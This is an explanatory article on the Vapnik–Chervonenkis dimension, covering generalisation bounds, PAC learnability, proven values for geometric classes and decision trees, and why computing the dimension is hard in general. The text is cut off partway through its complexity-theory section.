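# Why the VC dimension is known for only a few model classes, and what that means for generalisation bounds

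## What is the VC dimension, and what does knowing it give you?

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how rich a family of classifiers is. A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into two groups, such as spam and not spam, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can sort in every possible way. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule fitted to past examples will work on new ones, uses the VC dimension to limit how much better a classifier can perform on the past examples than on new ones. The dimension is named after the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who drafted their results in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971).

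### Why training error misleads

In binary classification, each input gets one of two labels, yes or no. An input is a list of d numbers called features, which for an email might include its length and how many links it contains. The theory assumes that the n examples used for fitting, and all future examples, are drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution over pairs of input and label. As Burges (1998) points out in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, the label need not be a fixed function of the input, so two emails with identical features may have different labels.

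A model with adjustable parameters defines a set of classifiers, one for each setting of the parameters. This set is called the model's hypothesis class, or class for short. The learner is the entire procedure that uses the data to pick one classifier from the class, including the optimiser and the stopping rule. The training error of the chosen classifier is its share of mistakes on the n training examples, and its true error is its expected share of mistakes on new examples from the same distribution. Only the training error can be computed, because the distribution is unknown. The generalisation gap is true error minus training error.

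For a classifier fixed before seeing the data, training error is a fair estimate of true error. Each example is like a toss of a biased coin, so by the law of large numbers the observed frequency of mistakes approaches the true one as the sample grows. Training error is no longer a fair estimate if the classifier was picked because it does well on the data. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all guess at random on the same ten examples. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. A learner that keeps the best performer will therefore usually have a training error of zero and a true error of 50%.

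Burges gives an extreme case, the "notebook classifier", which stores the label of each training example in a notebook and gives every other input the same label. If half of all inputs are yes and half are no, it has no training error and is wrong half the time on new inputs.

The 1971 paper, *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, starts from a limitation of the law of large numbers, which covers one event at a time, whereas a learner compares a whole class of classifiers on one sample. The learner needs uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for every classifier in the class at once. Some classes never have it. One example is the class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, with inputs spread evenly over the interval. Any finite sample can be covered by a collection of tiny open intervals that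 together have almost no probability.

*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) gives a theorem about learners that minimise training error. As data accumulate, such a learner's results approach the best the class can offer if and only if the largest amount by which any classifier's true error exceeds its training error shrinks to zero. Any analysis of such a learner therefore has to account for the classifier with the largest gap between the two errors, even though the learner will use only one classifier.

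### Shattering and the growth function

Uniform convergence depends on how many different ways a class can label a finite set of points. In one simple class, the input is a single number and each classifier has a threshold a. It outputs yes for numbers up to a and no for numbers above it.

A threshold of a = 6 gives yes to a point at 5, and a = 4 gives it no. The class therefore shatters this point, meaning it can produce every possible yes/no labelling of it. Two points at 3 and 5 have four possible labellings. A threshold of 2 gives no to both points, a threshold of 4 gives yes to 3 and no to 5, and a threshold of 6 gives yes to both. The remaining labelling, no to 3 and yes to 5, would need a threshold that is both below 3 and at least 5, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any two points on the line, so thresholds shatter no pair of points.

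The VC dimension h of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. Thresholds have h = 1. The class only has to shatter one set of size h, not every set of that size. For example, straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they shatter three points at the corners of a triangle, even though they can't shatter three points in a row, where no line separates the middle point from both outer ones. Linear classifiers on d features have VC dimension d + 1, as the next section proves.

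The growth function m(n) gives more detail than the VC dimension h. It is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on n points, over all placements of the points. It is at most 2ⁿ, and equals 2ⁿ exactly when n ≤ h. For thresholds, m(n) = n + 1, because the labelling depends only on how many points lie below the threshold, which can be any number from 0 to n.

What happens beyond h is the surprising part. One might expect a class that just fails to shatter some number of points to go on producing nearly all the labellings of larger sets. It cannot. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972, a class of VC dimension h satisfies

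m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,h),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n ≥ h this sum is at most (en/h)^h, with e ≈ 2.718. The exponent is now h, a constant, so the count grows like a power of n and no longer doubles with each extra point.

| Points n | All labellings, 2ⁿ | Most that a class with h = 1 can produce | Most that a class with h = 3 can produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
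| 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 1,351 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 101 | 166,751 |

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a slightly weaker version by induction in 1971, with h + 1 as the power. A tighter version of their argument is short. Take n points and set the last one aside. Each labelling that the class can produce on the other n − 1 points extends to the last point in one way or both. Say that a labellings extend in one way and b extend in both. The class then produces a + 2b labellings on all n points, which is the a + b labellings on n − 1 points plus an extra b. These b labellings cannot shatter any h of the n − 1 points, because adding the last point, which can take either label, would give h + 1 shattered points. So b obeys the limit for VC dimension h − 1. The limit for (h, n) is therefore the limit for (h, n − 1) plus the limit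 for (h − 1, n − 1). This is the addition rule of Pascal's triangle, and it produces the sum of binomial coefficients above.

### Vapnik's bound

A capacity bound is a guarantee on the generalisation gap computed from the richness of the class. The best known is Vapnik's. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, every classifier in a class of VC dimension h has a generalisation gap of at most

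√( ( h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ) / n ).

Burges states this guarantee in an equivalent form, and Scott (2006) states it in exactly this form in *CSCE 990 Lecture 4*. Here δ is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

Each part of the formula comes from a step in the 1971 proof. True error is defined over an infinite population, on which a class may contain infinitely many distinct classifiers. To avoid this difficulty, Vapnik and Chervonenkis imagine a second sample of n examples beside the real one. Suppose some classifier's training error differs from its true error by more than ε. If n is at least 2/ε², the same classifier's error rate on the second sample will be within ε/2 of its true error at least half the time, and its error rates on the two samples will then differ by more than ε/2. So the chance that some classifier's training error is off by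 more than ε is at most twice the chance that some classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2, which depends on only 2n points.

Classifiers that label the 2n points identically make the same mistakes, so only the distinct labellings matter, and there are at most m(2n) of them. If the 2n examples are split at random into two halves of n, the probability that a given labelling's error rates on the two halves differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−ε²n/8). Summing over the labellings, and doubling to account for the previous step, gives the 1971 result that the probability of any classifier in the class having a gap larger than ε is at most 4·m(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8).

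*The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) gives a sharper inequality, 4·m(2n)·exp(−ε²n), which has the same form without the 8. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives √((ln m(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n). The Sauer–Shelah lemma then lets us replace ln m(2n) with h(ln(2n/h) + 1) to get the final bound. The 2n comes from the imagined second sample, the 4 from two factors of 2 in the proof, and the division by n from the way averages vary less as examples accumulate. If h were infinite, ln m(2n) would be 2n·ln 2, the n would cancel, and more data would not bring the bound towards zero.

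A linear classifier on 10 features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a cut-off. The class of all such classifiers has VC dimension 11. With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the VC dimension term is 11 × (ln(20,000/11) + 1) ≈ 93.56 and the confidence term is ln(80) ≈ 4.38. Dividing their sum, 97.94, by 10,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.099. A classifier from this class with a training error of 5% therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error below 15%.

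That number is small largely because of the lemma, which limits the 11-dimensional class to at most about 4 × 10⁴⁰ labellings of 20,000 points, out of about 10⁶⁰²⁰ conceivable ones. Cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% moves the bound only from 0.099 to 0.101. The number of examples has a larger effect, since 1,000 examples give a bound of 0.27 and 100,000 give 0.035. The constants matter as well, since the 1971 inequality would give a weaker bound of 0.28 for the same 10,000 examples.

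Burges points out that the formula includes neither the data distribution nor the learner. The guarantee covers every classifier in the class, so it holds for whichever one the learner returns. Anyone who knows h can easily compute the bound.

That makes it possible, in principle, to choose between models without more data. Suppose the same 10,000 examples come with 100 features instead of 10. The linear class now has h = 101, and the bound on the gap rises to 0.25. By this measure, the extra 90 features are worth adding only if they lower training error by more than 15 percentage points. Vapnik turned this idea into a method called structural risk minimisation, which arranges classes in a nested sequence of increasing h, fits a classifier in each, and keeps the one with the smallest sum of training error and the bound on the gap.

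How well the bound guides the choice of model depends on how close it is to the actual gap. A low bound is informative, but a high one may only mean that the bound is loose. Burges's notebook, with room for all n examples, has h = n, and for large n the formula gives about 1.3 where the real gap is 0.5. A limit above 1 on an error rate is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. In the lecture slides *Learning Theory*, Boots recommends picking the model with the smallest bound, but adds that this is sensible only if the bound is fairly tight, "which it usually isn't".

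### Which classes are learnable at all

The VC dimension also determines whether a finite number of examples can ever be enough to learn a class. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave this question its standard form in 1984, in a framework now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The framework assumes that some unknown member of the class, the target, labels every input correctly. The class is learnable if, for any tolerated error ε and any failure chance δ, some learner can reach a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ from a finite number of examples. That number must be the same for every target in the class and every distribution of inputs.

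In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, setting aside trivial classes and a mild technical condition. If h is finite, any learner that returns a member of the class with no training error succeeds when the number of examples is at least the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8h/ε)·log₂(13/ε). For the 11-dimensional linear class, about 6,200 examples are enough for an error of at most 10% with 99% confidence.

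The other direction has a simple proof, which uses a distribution that puts equal probability on each of h points that the class shatters, and none elsewhere. The labels of m of these points give a learner no information about the labels of the rest, since the class contains a classifier for every way of labelling them. Any prediction for an unseen point is therefore wrong for exactly half of the possible targets. Averaged over targets, the learner's error is at least (h − m)/2h, so at least one target must give an error that large. If h is infinite, the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, so no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee a small error.

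The same argument shows that the number of examples needed must grow with h. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, sharpened it to show that every learner needs at least on the order of (h + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The upper bound remained larger by a factor of about log(1/ε) for a quarter of a century, until Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the gap with a learner that trains many classifiers on overlapping portions of the data and takes a majority vote. Up to a constant factor, then, the number of examples needed is (h + ln(1/δ))/ε, so doubling a large h roughly doubles it.

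A bound that holds up to a constant factor can still leave a wide range of possible sample sizes. With the explicit constants that Hanneke quotes for the older lower bounds, the class with VC dimension 11 needs at least 42 examples for 10% error and 99% confidence, while 6,200 are certainly enough. The theory therefore gives the scaling of the sample size much more precisely than the sample size itself.

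Valiant's setting also makes learning easier by assuming that the class contains a perfect classifier. Without that assumption, in the agnostic setting, the aim is to come within ε of the best classifier in the class, and the number of examples needed rises to the order of h/ε². The difference is large when ε is small. For the linear class and ε = 0.01, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives about 91,000 examples, while Vapnik's bound, which doesn't assume a perfect classifier, requires more than 1.5 million to bring the gap down to 0.01.

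Theorists are still studying the cases in between. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) considers labels that follow a fixed rule which may lie outside the class. It obtains a rate close to 1/ε when any two classifiers in the class disagree on only a limited number of inputs. Linear classifiers on real-valued features can disagree on infinitely many inputs, and for such classes the rate remains 1/ε².

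### What the theorem takes for granted

All of these results apply to a single class, fixed before the data arrive. An analyst who tries a linear model, dislikes the result and moves to a richer one has in effect searched both classes, so the final model's h alone understates the search. To account for this, structural risk minimisation fixes the list of classes in advance and divides δ among them. This loosens the bound only slightly, because δ enters through a logarithm.

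The bound depends just as much on the emails being independent. If 9,000 of the 10,000 emails are near-copies of the other 1,000, the effective n is closer to 1,000, and the bound for the linear class is nearer 0.27 than 0.099. The bound also doesn't apply to next year's emails if they come from a different distribution.

The last condition is that the guarantee must cover the worst case. The impossibility proof uses a distribution concentrated on a shattered set, which real data need not resemble, and a single number of examples must be enough for even the hardest target in the class. Blumer and colleagues give the example of the class of all finite unions of intervals on a line. Its VC dimension is infinite, so no fixed number of examples suffices for every target. Yet they describe a practical algorithm that learns any target made of a few intervals from a relatively small sample, whatever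 the distribution. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of intervals in the target.

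## For which model classes is the VC dimension known?

In *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (2011), McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish write that apart from a few special cases the VC dimension is "hard or impossible to calculate analytically". They call it "entirely unavailable" for support vector machines, multi-layer neural networks and random forests. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose boundary is placed as far as possible from the examples on either side, often after the inputs are transformed, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.

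The claim that the VC dimension is known for only a few model classes is roughly right for exact values but too strong for bounds. Mathematicians know the exact value for a modest number of geometric classes, and know it up to a constant or logarithmic factor for decision trees and several other classes. Some classes have lower and upper bounds that are far apart, and some have an infinite VC dimension.

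### Two proofs in full

An axis-aligned box sets a lower and an upper limit on each feature and outputs yes when every feature lies within its limits. For example, a box might accept emails with 100 to 500 words and at most two links. The class of all such boxes on d features has VC dimension 2d.

The VC dimension h is at least 2d because the class shatters the 2d points that have one feature equal to 1 or −1 and all other features equal to 0. For any labelling of these points, some box contains exactly the points labelled yes. Its upper limit for each feature is 1 if the point with a 1 in that feature is labelled yes, and ½ if it is labelled no. Its lower limit is −1 if the point with a −1 in that feature is labelled yes, and −½ if it is labelled no.

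To show that h is at most 2d, take any 2d + 1 points. For each feature, mark one point with the smallest value and one with the largest. This marks at most 2d points, so at least one stays unmarked. Label the marked points yes and an unmarked one no. A box that contains all the marked points spans the full range of every feature, so it also contains the unmarked point, and so no box produces this labelling.

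The VC dimension of linear classifiers on d features is at least d + 1, because they can label in every possible way the set made up of the origin and the d points that have one feature equal to 1 and the rest 0. For any choice of labels, each feature gets a weight of 1 if its point should be labelled yes and −1 if it should be labelled no. The origin always scores 0, so a cut-off of −½ labels it yes and a cut-off of ½ labels it no. The other points score 1 or −1, so either cut-off labels them correctly.

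The upper limit rests on a theorem of the mathematician Johann Radon. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions split into two groups such that some weighted average of one group is the same point as some weighted average of the other. To see why, look for numbers α₁, …, α_{d+2}, not all zero, such that

α₁x₁ + … + α_{d+2}x_{d+2} = 0 and α₁ + … + α_{d+2} = 0.

These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns, so a non-zero solution exists. Its α's add up to zero, so some are positive and some negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by the sum of the positive α's gives two equal weighted averages, one for each group of points, with weights that add up to 1.

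Suppose we label the points with positive α yes and the others no. If a linear classifier produced this labelling, every yes-point would score above the cut-off, and so would their weighted average. Every no-point would score at or below the cut-off, and so would their weighted average. But the two averages are the same point, so no linear classifier can produce this labelling. Therefore no set of d + 2 points is shattered, and h = d + 1. In the plane, the theorem covers two cases. Either one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or the four points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross.

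The lower limit in each proof needs only one set of points and a way to produce every labelling of it. The upper limit needs an argument that covers every set of the next size, and there are infinitely many of those. Finding one set of 2d + 1 points that boxes fail to shatter would not show that they fail to shatter the others. Both proofs succeed because a simple fact (every finite set has extreme points, every d + 2 points have a Radon split) gives an impossible labelling for any set of that size. Where nobody has found such a fact, the exact value remains unknown.

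### Other exact values

The VC dimension is also known for polynomial classifiers. A polynomial classifier of degree k multiplies features together, up to k at a time, gives each product a weight, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. With d features, there are C(d+k, k) products, including the constant, whose weight sets the cut-off. If each product counts as a new feature, the classifier is linear, so the argument from Radon's theorem gives C(d+k, k) as an upper limit. This number is also a lower limit, because the products are linearly independent functions. One can therefore choose C(d+k, k) points at which their values form an invertible matrix, and solve for weights that produce any labelling. With 10 features, going from degree 1 to degree 2 raises h from 11 to 66, and Vapnik's bound for the 10,000 emails of the last section rises from 0.099 to 0.21. With 100 features and degree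 3, h is 176,851.

A ball classifier outputs yes for points within some distance of a centre. Richard Dudley showed in 1979 that balls have VC dimension d + 1, the same as linear classifiers. His key step was to compare two balls, A and B. The squared distance to A's centre minus the squared distance to B's centre is a linear function of the point, because the squared terms cancel, so a flat boundary separates the part of A outside B from the part of B outside A. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points can be split into two groups that no flat boundary separates. If balls shattered the points, one ball would pick out exactly the first group and another exactly the second, so a flat boundary would separate the groups, which contradicts the theorem.

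Small changes to a class can change its VC dimension. Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning*, point out that people sometimes misquote Dudley's result for balls as d + 2. That is the VC dimension of a different class, in which the classifier may answer yes either inside or outside the ball. Cubes are boxes with equal sides, so 2d is an upper limit for them too, but their exact value is (3d + 1)/2, rounded down.

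Convex polygons in the plane with k corners have VC dimension 2k + 1. They can produce every labelling of 2k + 1 points evenly spaced on a circle, because the points labelled no, which must lie outside the polygon, form at most k separate runs, and one side can cut off each run. They cannot produce every labelling of any 2k + 2 points. If one point lies inside the convex hull of the others, no convex polygon can contain the others and exclude it. Otherwise the points are the corners of a convex polygon, and alternating the labels around it gives k + 1 points labelled no, each of which needs its own side to exclude it.

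Exact VC dimensions quickly become laborious to work out. The class of straight lines in the plane, where each line labels a point positive only if the point lies on it, has VC dimension 2. It can't be 3, because no line contains all three points of a triangle, and a line through two of three points in a row also contains the third. Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead (2025) showed in *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* that the VC dimension is 5 for pairs of lines and 9 for triples. Showing that it is at least 9 for triples means finding nine points such that, for each of their 512 subsets, some three lines cover that subset and miss the other points. Showing that it is at most 9 means ruling out every arrangement of ten points. The proof uses only the fact that two points determine a line, but it needs a long list of conditions on which points may line up. Exactly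 five essentially different arrangements of nine points meet these conditions.

A one-feature threshold rule outputs yes when one chosen feature is at most some value a. Gey (2012), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Axis-Parallel Cuts*, showed that h grows only like log₂ d for these rules. They are a special case of linear classifiers, for which h grows in proportion to d. Each feature arranges the n points in one order, and a threshold on that feature picks out the points at the front, so each feature supplies at most one subset of any given size. Shattering n points requires picking out all C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) subsets of size ⌊n/2⌋ (n/2 rounded down), which takes at least that many features. Gey proved that this many features are also enough, so h is the largest n with C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) ≤ d. With a million features, h is only 22.

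A rule that may output yes on either side of its threshold is called a decision stump. *Decision trees as partitioning machines to characterize their generalization properties* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2020) showed that the VC dimension of stumps is exactly the largest n with C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) ≤ 2d. Gey's result already implied that it could be no larger, but proving that it is this large took an argument from graph theory. The order of growth is enough for many uses. For example, *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (2026) uses the fact that the VC dimension is of order log d to analyse boosting, a method that combines many simple rules into one classifier.

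| Class | VC dimension | Example | Proof or source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 2 | Boxes with d = 1 |
| Unions of k intervals | 2k | 10 for k = 5 | Eleftheriou and colleagues |
| Axis-aligned boxes | 2d | 20 for d = 10 | Smallest and largest values |
| Axis-aligned cubes | ⌊(3d + 1)/2⌋ | 15 for d = 10 | Do and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Linear classifiers | d + 1 | 11 for d = 10 | Radon's theorem |
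| Balls | d + 1 | 11 for d = 10 | Dudley, as told by Do and colleagues |
| Convex polygons with k corners | 2k + 1 | 11 for k = 5 | Points on a circle |
| Polynomial classifiers of degree k | C(d+k, k) | 66 for d = 10, k = 2 | Radon's theorem on products of features |
| One-feature threshold rules | largest n with C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) ≤ d | 5 for d = 10 | Gey |
| Decision stumps | largest n with C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) ≤ 2d | 6 for d = 10 | Leboeuf and colleagues |
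| Unions of one, two and three lines in the plane | 2, 5 and 9 | | Eleftheriou and colleagues |

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a one-feature rule at each internal node and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. A tree with N internal nodes has N + 1 leaves, and a stump is a tree with one internal node. An exact formula for the VC dimension is known for stumps, but not for trees with even two internal nodes.

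We can spread N + 1 points along one feature and choose the thresholds so that each point falls in its own leaf. Choosing the leaf labels then gives any labelling of the points, so h is at least N + 1.

Leboeuf and colleagues knew of no upper limit on the VC dimension of trees of a fixed shape on real-valued features before their own. They derive theirs by counting the ways a tree can divide m points into two groups. Each node can split the points in at most about md ways, one for each choice of feature and of gap between neighbouring values. By induction over the nodes, the whole tree can divide the points in at most (14md)^N ways. Shattering m points takes 2^(m−1) − 1 such divisions, which exceeds (14md)^N for large m, so h is at most of order N log(Nd). The paper's abstract describes the VC dimension as "of order" N log(Nd), but the proof establishes only the upper limit.

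For a full tree of height 10, with 1,023 internal nodes, on 100 features, the lower limit on the VC dimension h is 1,024, and solving the counting inequality gives an upper limit of about 25,700. A simpler formula in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026), 10 · 2^H · (H + log₂ d) for trees of height H on d features, gives a looser upper limit of about 170,000. Vapnik's bound on the generalisation gap is 0.5 with about 19,000 examples if h is 1,024, but reaching 0.5 takes about 470,000 examples if h is 25,700.

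The counting argument extends to random forests. If 501 trees of this shape vote, the number of labellings the forest can produce is at most the product of the numbers for the individual trees, so h is at most about 17.7 million. "Entirely unavailable" is therefore no longer accurate for random forests, although Vapnik's bound with that h would reach 0.5 only with more than 300 million examples.

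The limits have had a practical use for trees of moderate size. Leboeuf and colleagues grew trees greedily in the usual way, then pruned them by replacing a branch with a leaf whenever this lowered a growth-function bound on the true error. The pruned trees were more accurate than those of CART, the standard pruning method, on some of the 19 datasets, and no examples had to be set aside for choosing the tree. *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2022) extended the limits to categorical features and found the same advantage over two standard pruning methods on 25 datasets. Pruning only compares trees with one another, so a bound that is too large by a similar factor for all of them can still rank them well.

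### Unions of half-spaces

A richer class than linear classifiers combines k of them and outputs yes if at least one of them does, so the region where it outputs yes is a union of k half-spaces. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that the VC dimension of this class is exactly 2k + 1 in the plane. In three dimensions it is at most 4k.

For higher dimensions, a general upper limit was known. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, k classifiers from a class of VC dimension h can label m points in at most (em/h)^(hk) ways. Shattering m points takes 2^m labellings, so the combined class has a VC dimension of at most 2hk·log₂(3k). For 100 linear classifiers on 10 features, this limit is about 18,100, while the model has 1,100 parameters.

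Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018) proved in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* that the value is of order dk log k from four dimensions up, so the old upper limit is right up to a constant factor. Whether the logarithm was needed had been an open question for almost thirty years. Many researchers had expected the value to be of order dk, and several papers had assumed it. The journal version appeared as *Tight Lower Bounds on the VC-dimension of Geometric Set Systems* (2019). Do and colleagues quote the result for three dimensions as well, but the limit of 4k rules that out.

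The lower bound again comes from constructing a specific set of points. An earlier theorem gives a collection of boxes in d/2 dimensions, numbering on the order of dk log k. For any selection of these boxes, some set of at most k points includes a point in every selected box and none in the others. The proof then swaps the roles of boxes and points. Each box becomes a point in d dimensions, whose coordinates are the box's lower limits and the reciprocals of its upper limits. Each original point q becomes a list of d cut-offs b₁, …, b_d, and q lies in a box exactly when every coordinate xᵢ of that box's point is at most bᵢ.

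These are d conditions, but a half-space is defined by only one. To combine them, we can stretch each coordinate until any two successive values differ by a factor of more than d. The single condition x₁/b₁ + … + x_d/b_d ≤ d is then equivalent to all d conditions. If every xᵢ is at most bᵢ, the sum is at most d. If some xᵢ is larger than bᵢ, it is more than d times larger, so its term alone exceeds d. The k points now correspond to k half-spaces, which together can cover any subset of the new points without covering the others.

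The logarithm matters outside learning theory because some algorithms for clustering large datasets work on a small weighted sample whose required size depends on this VC dimension. Csikós and colleagues list published sample sizes that need an extra factor of log k.

### Classes with wide gaps

A bound that is correct up to a logarithmic factor can still leave a wide range of possible values. Do and colleagues studied balls in city-block distance, which adds up the differences in each feature. With 30 features, their results place the VC dimension between 50 and about 860. For distances that raise the differences to a power p before adding them, they know of exact values only for ordinary distance, where p = 2, and for the limit of large p, where the balls become cubes.

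The gap is wider still for polytopes, the equivalent of polygons in d dimensions. If the class limits the number of flat faces to k, the half-space results apply and the VC dimension is of order dk log k from four dimensions up. Much less is known if the class limits the number of corners to k, because a polytope with k corners can have on the order of k^(d/2) faces. Counting faces gave an upper limit of roughly d²k^(d/2). Philip Long and Manfred Warmuth asked whether the VC dimension grows only polynomially with d. About 30 years later, Kupavskii (2020) proved in *The VC-dimension of k-vertex d-polytopes* that it does, with an upper limit of 8d²k·log₂ k.

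For 100 corners in 10 dimensions, this improved the upper limit from about a trillion to about 530,000. The VC dimension is at least k, because any subset of k points on a sphere forms the corners of a polytope that contains none of the other points. In this example, it therefore lies between 100 and about 530,000. Some neural networks also belong in this group, depending on the function each unit computes.

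### Infinite values and the number of parameters

In most rows of the table, the VC dimension is close to the number of adjustable parameters. A box has 2d limits and a VC dimension of 2d. A linear classifier has d weights plus a cut-off, and a VC dimension of d + 1. This makes it tempting to estimate the VC dimension by counting parameters when there is no proof.

The standard counterexample has one parameter. The input is a single number x, and the classifier outputs yes when sin(ωx) is positive. To shatter m points, place them at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any labelling, set

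ω = π(1 + the sum of 10^i over the points i that should get no).

If the first three points should get yes, no and yes, then ω = π(1 + 100) = 101π, and the three values of ωx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. The sine is positive for the first, negative for the second and positive for the third. The method works for any m. In ωx for point j, the terms from later points are even multiples of π, so they don't affect the sine, and the terms from earlier points add only a small positive amount. If point j's label is no, its own term adds π and flips the sign. The class therefore shatters arbitrarily large sets, and h is infinite. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* compares the sine wave to a slalom between the points, and gives the nearest-neighbour classifier as another class with infinite h.

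Even so, this class does not shatter every set. For example, no ω gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels yes, yes, no, yes. The first two labels require ω to lie between 0 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π, and the third requires it to exceed π/3. Then sin(4ω) is negative, so the fourth label must be no. The VC dimension is infinite only if ω has unlimited precision, because each extra point needs another decimal digit. If a computer stores ω in 32 bits, the class has at most 2³² classifiers, so h cannot exceed 32.

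The parameter count can also be higher than the VC dimension. A threshold rule that writes its threshold as a sum of 1,000 adjustable numbers has 1,000 parameters and a VC dimension of 1. In less artificial classes, the count can be too low. A stump has a chosen feature, a threshold and a side to adjust, yet stumps on a million features have a VC dimension of 23. In four or more dimensions, the VC dimension of unions of k half-spaces exceeds their parameter count by a factor that grows like log k. Rectangles in the plane that can be rotated to any angle have five parameters and a VC dimension of 7.

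A class with infinite VC dimension can also be very close to one with finite VC dimension. In three or more dimensions, Do and colleagues construct measures of length that differ from ordinary length by less than any chosen percentage, but whose balls have infinite VC dimension. In the plane, the balls of every such measure have VC dimension 3. A small change in the measure can make the VC dimension infinite in higher dimensions because shattering depends only on which side of a boundary each point falls, however narrow the margin. Do and colleagues recover guarantees for some of these classes by assuming that the data are spread out enough for a small shift of the ball to change few labels.

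The same sensitivity affects the common hope that real data with many features lie near a surface of much lower dimension, and so have a lower effective VC dimension. If the data lie exactly on a flat k-dimensional subspace, ordinary balls can shatter at most k + 1 points, however many features there are. But Do and colleagues show that if the data can stray from the subspace by any distance above zero, balls can shatter d − k points, where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features and data very close to a 10-dimensional subspace, that is 990 points, almost as many as the 1,001 that balls can shatter with no restriction on the data.

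## Why is there no general way to compute it?

Each exact value in the last section came from a proof made for one family of classes. A general procedure would take a description of any class and return its VC dimension, h. Complexity theorists have strong evidence that no such procedure can be fast, and for some infinite classes none exists at all. How hard the problem is depends on how the class is described.

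### Three nested searches

The VC dimension h is at least k exactly when there is a set of k points such that, for every labelling of those points, there is a classifier in the class that produces it. Complexity theory sorts problems partly by how often such conditions switch between "there is" and "for every". P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains the problems with a single "there is", such as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether there is a way to set the variables of a logical formula that makes it true. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Each further switch moves a problem one level up the polynomial hierarchy. The condition on h has two switches, so deciding whether h is at least k is on the third level.

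The most compact description of a class is a circuit that takes the codes of a classifier and an input and outputs the label. With 100-bit codes, a small circuit can describe 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers. Marcus Schaefer proved in 1999 that, for classes described this way, deciding whether the VC dimension h is at least k is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Every problem on that level can be translated into this one, so a fast algorithm for computing h would give fast algorithms for all of them and for everything in NP.

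A typical third-level problem gives a formula φ over three blocks of yes/no variables and asks whether there is an x such that every y has a z that makes φ(x, y, z) true. The translation into a VC dimension problem uses the pairs (x, i) as inputs, with i from 1 to k, where k is the number of variables in y. It has one classifier for each triple (x, y, z). If φ(x, y, z) is true, the classifier outputs yes on the inputs (x, i) where yᵢ is yes, and no on all others. If φ(x, y, z) is false, it outputs no everywhere.

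If some x meets the requirement, the class shatters the k points (x, 1), …, (x, k), because every labelling y has a z whose classifier produces it. Conversely, if the class shatters some k points, one classifier outputs yes on all of them, so they share the same x and must be (x, 1), …, (x, k). Every labelling y except all-no then needs a z that makes φ true. The all-no labelling may lack such a z, because a classifier also outputs no on every point when φ is false. Adding one variable to y and making φ true whenever that variable is no covers this case.

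Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) point out in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* that even telling whether h is zero is NP-hard when a circuit describes the model class. We can turn any logical formula into a model class with a single input and one classifier for each setting of the formula's variables, which outputs yes if the setting satisfies the formula. After we add a classifier that always outputs no, h is 1 if some setting satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

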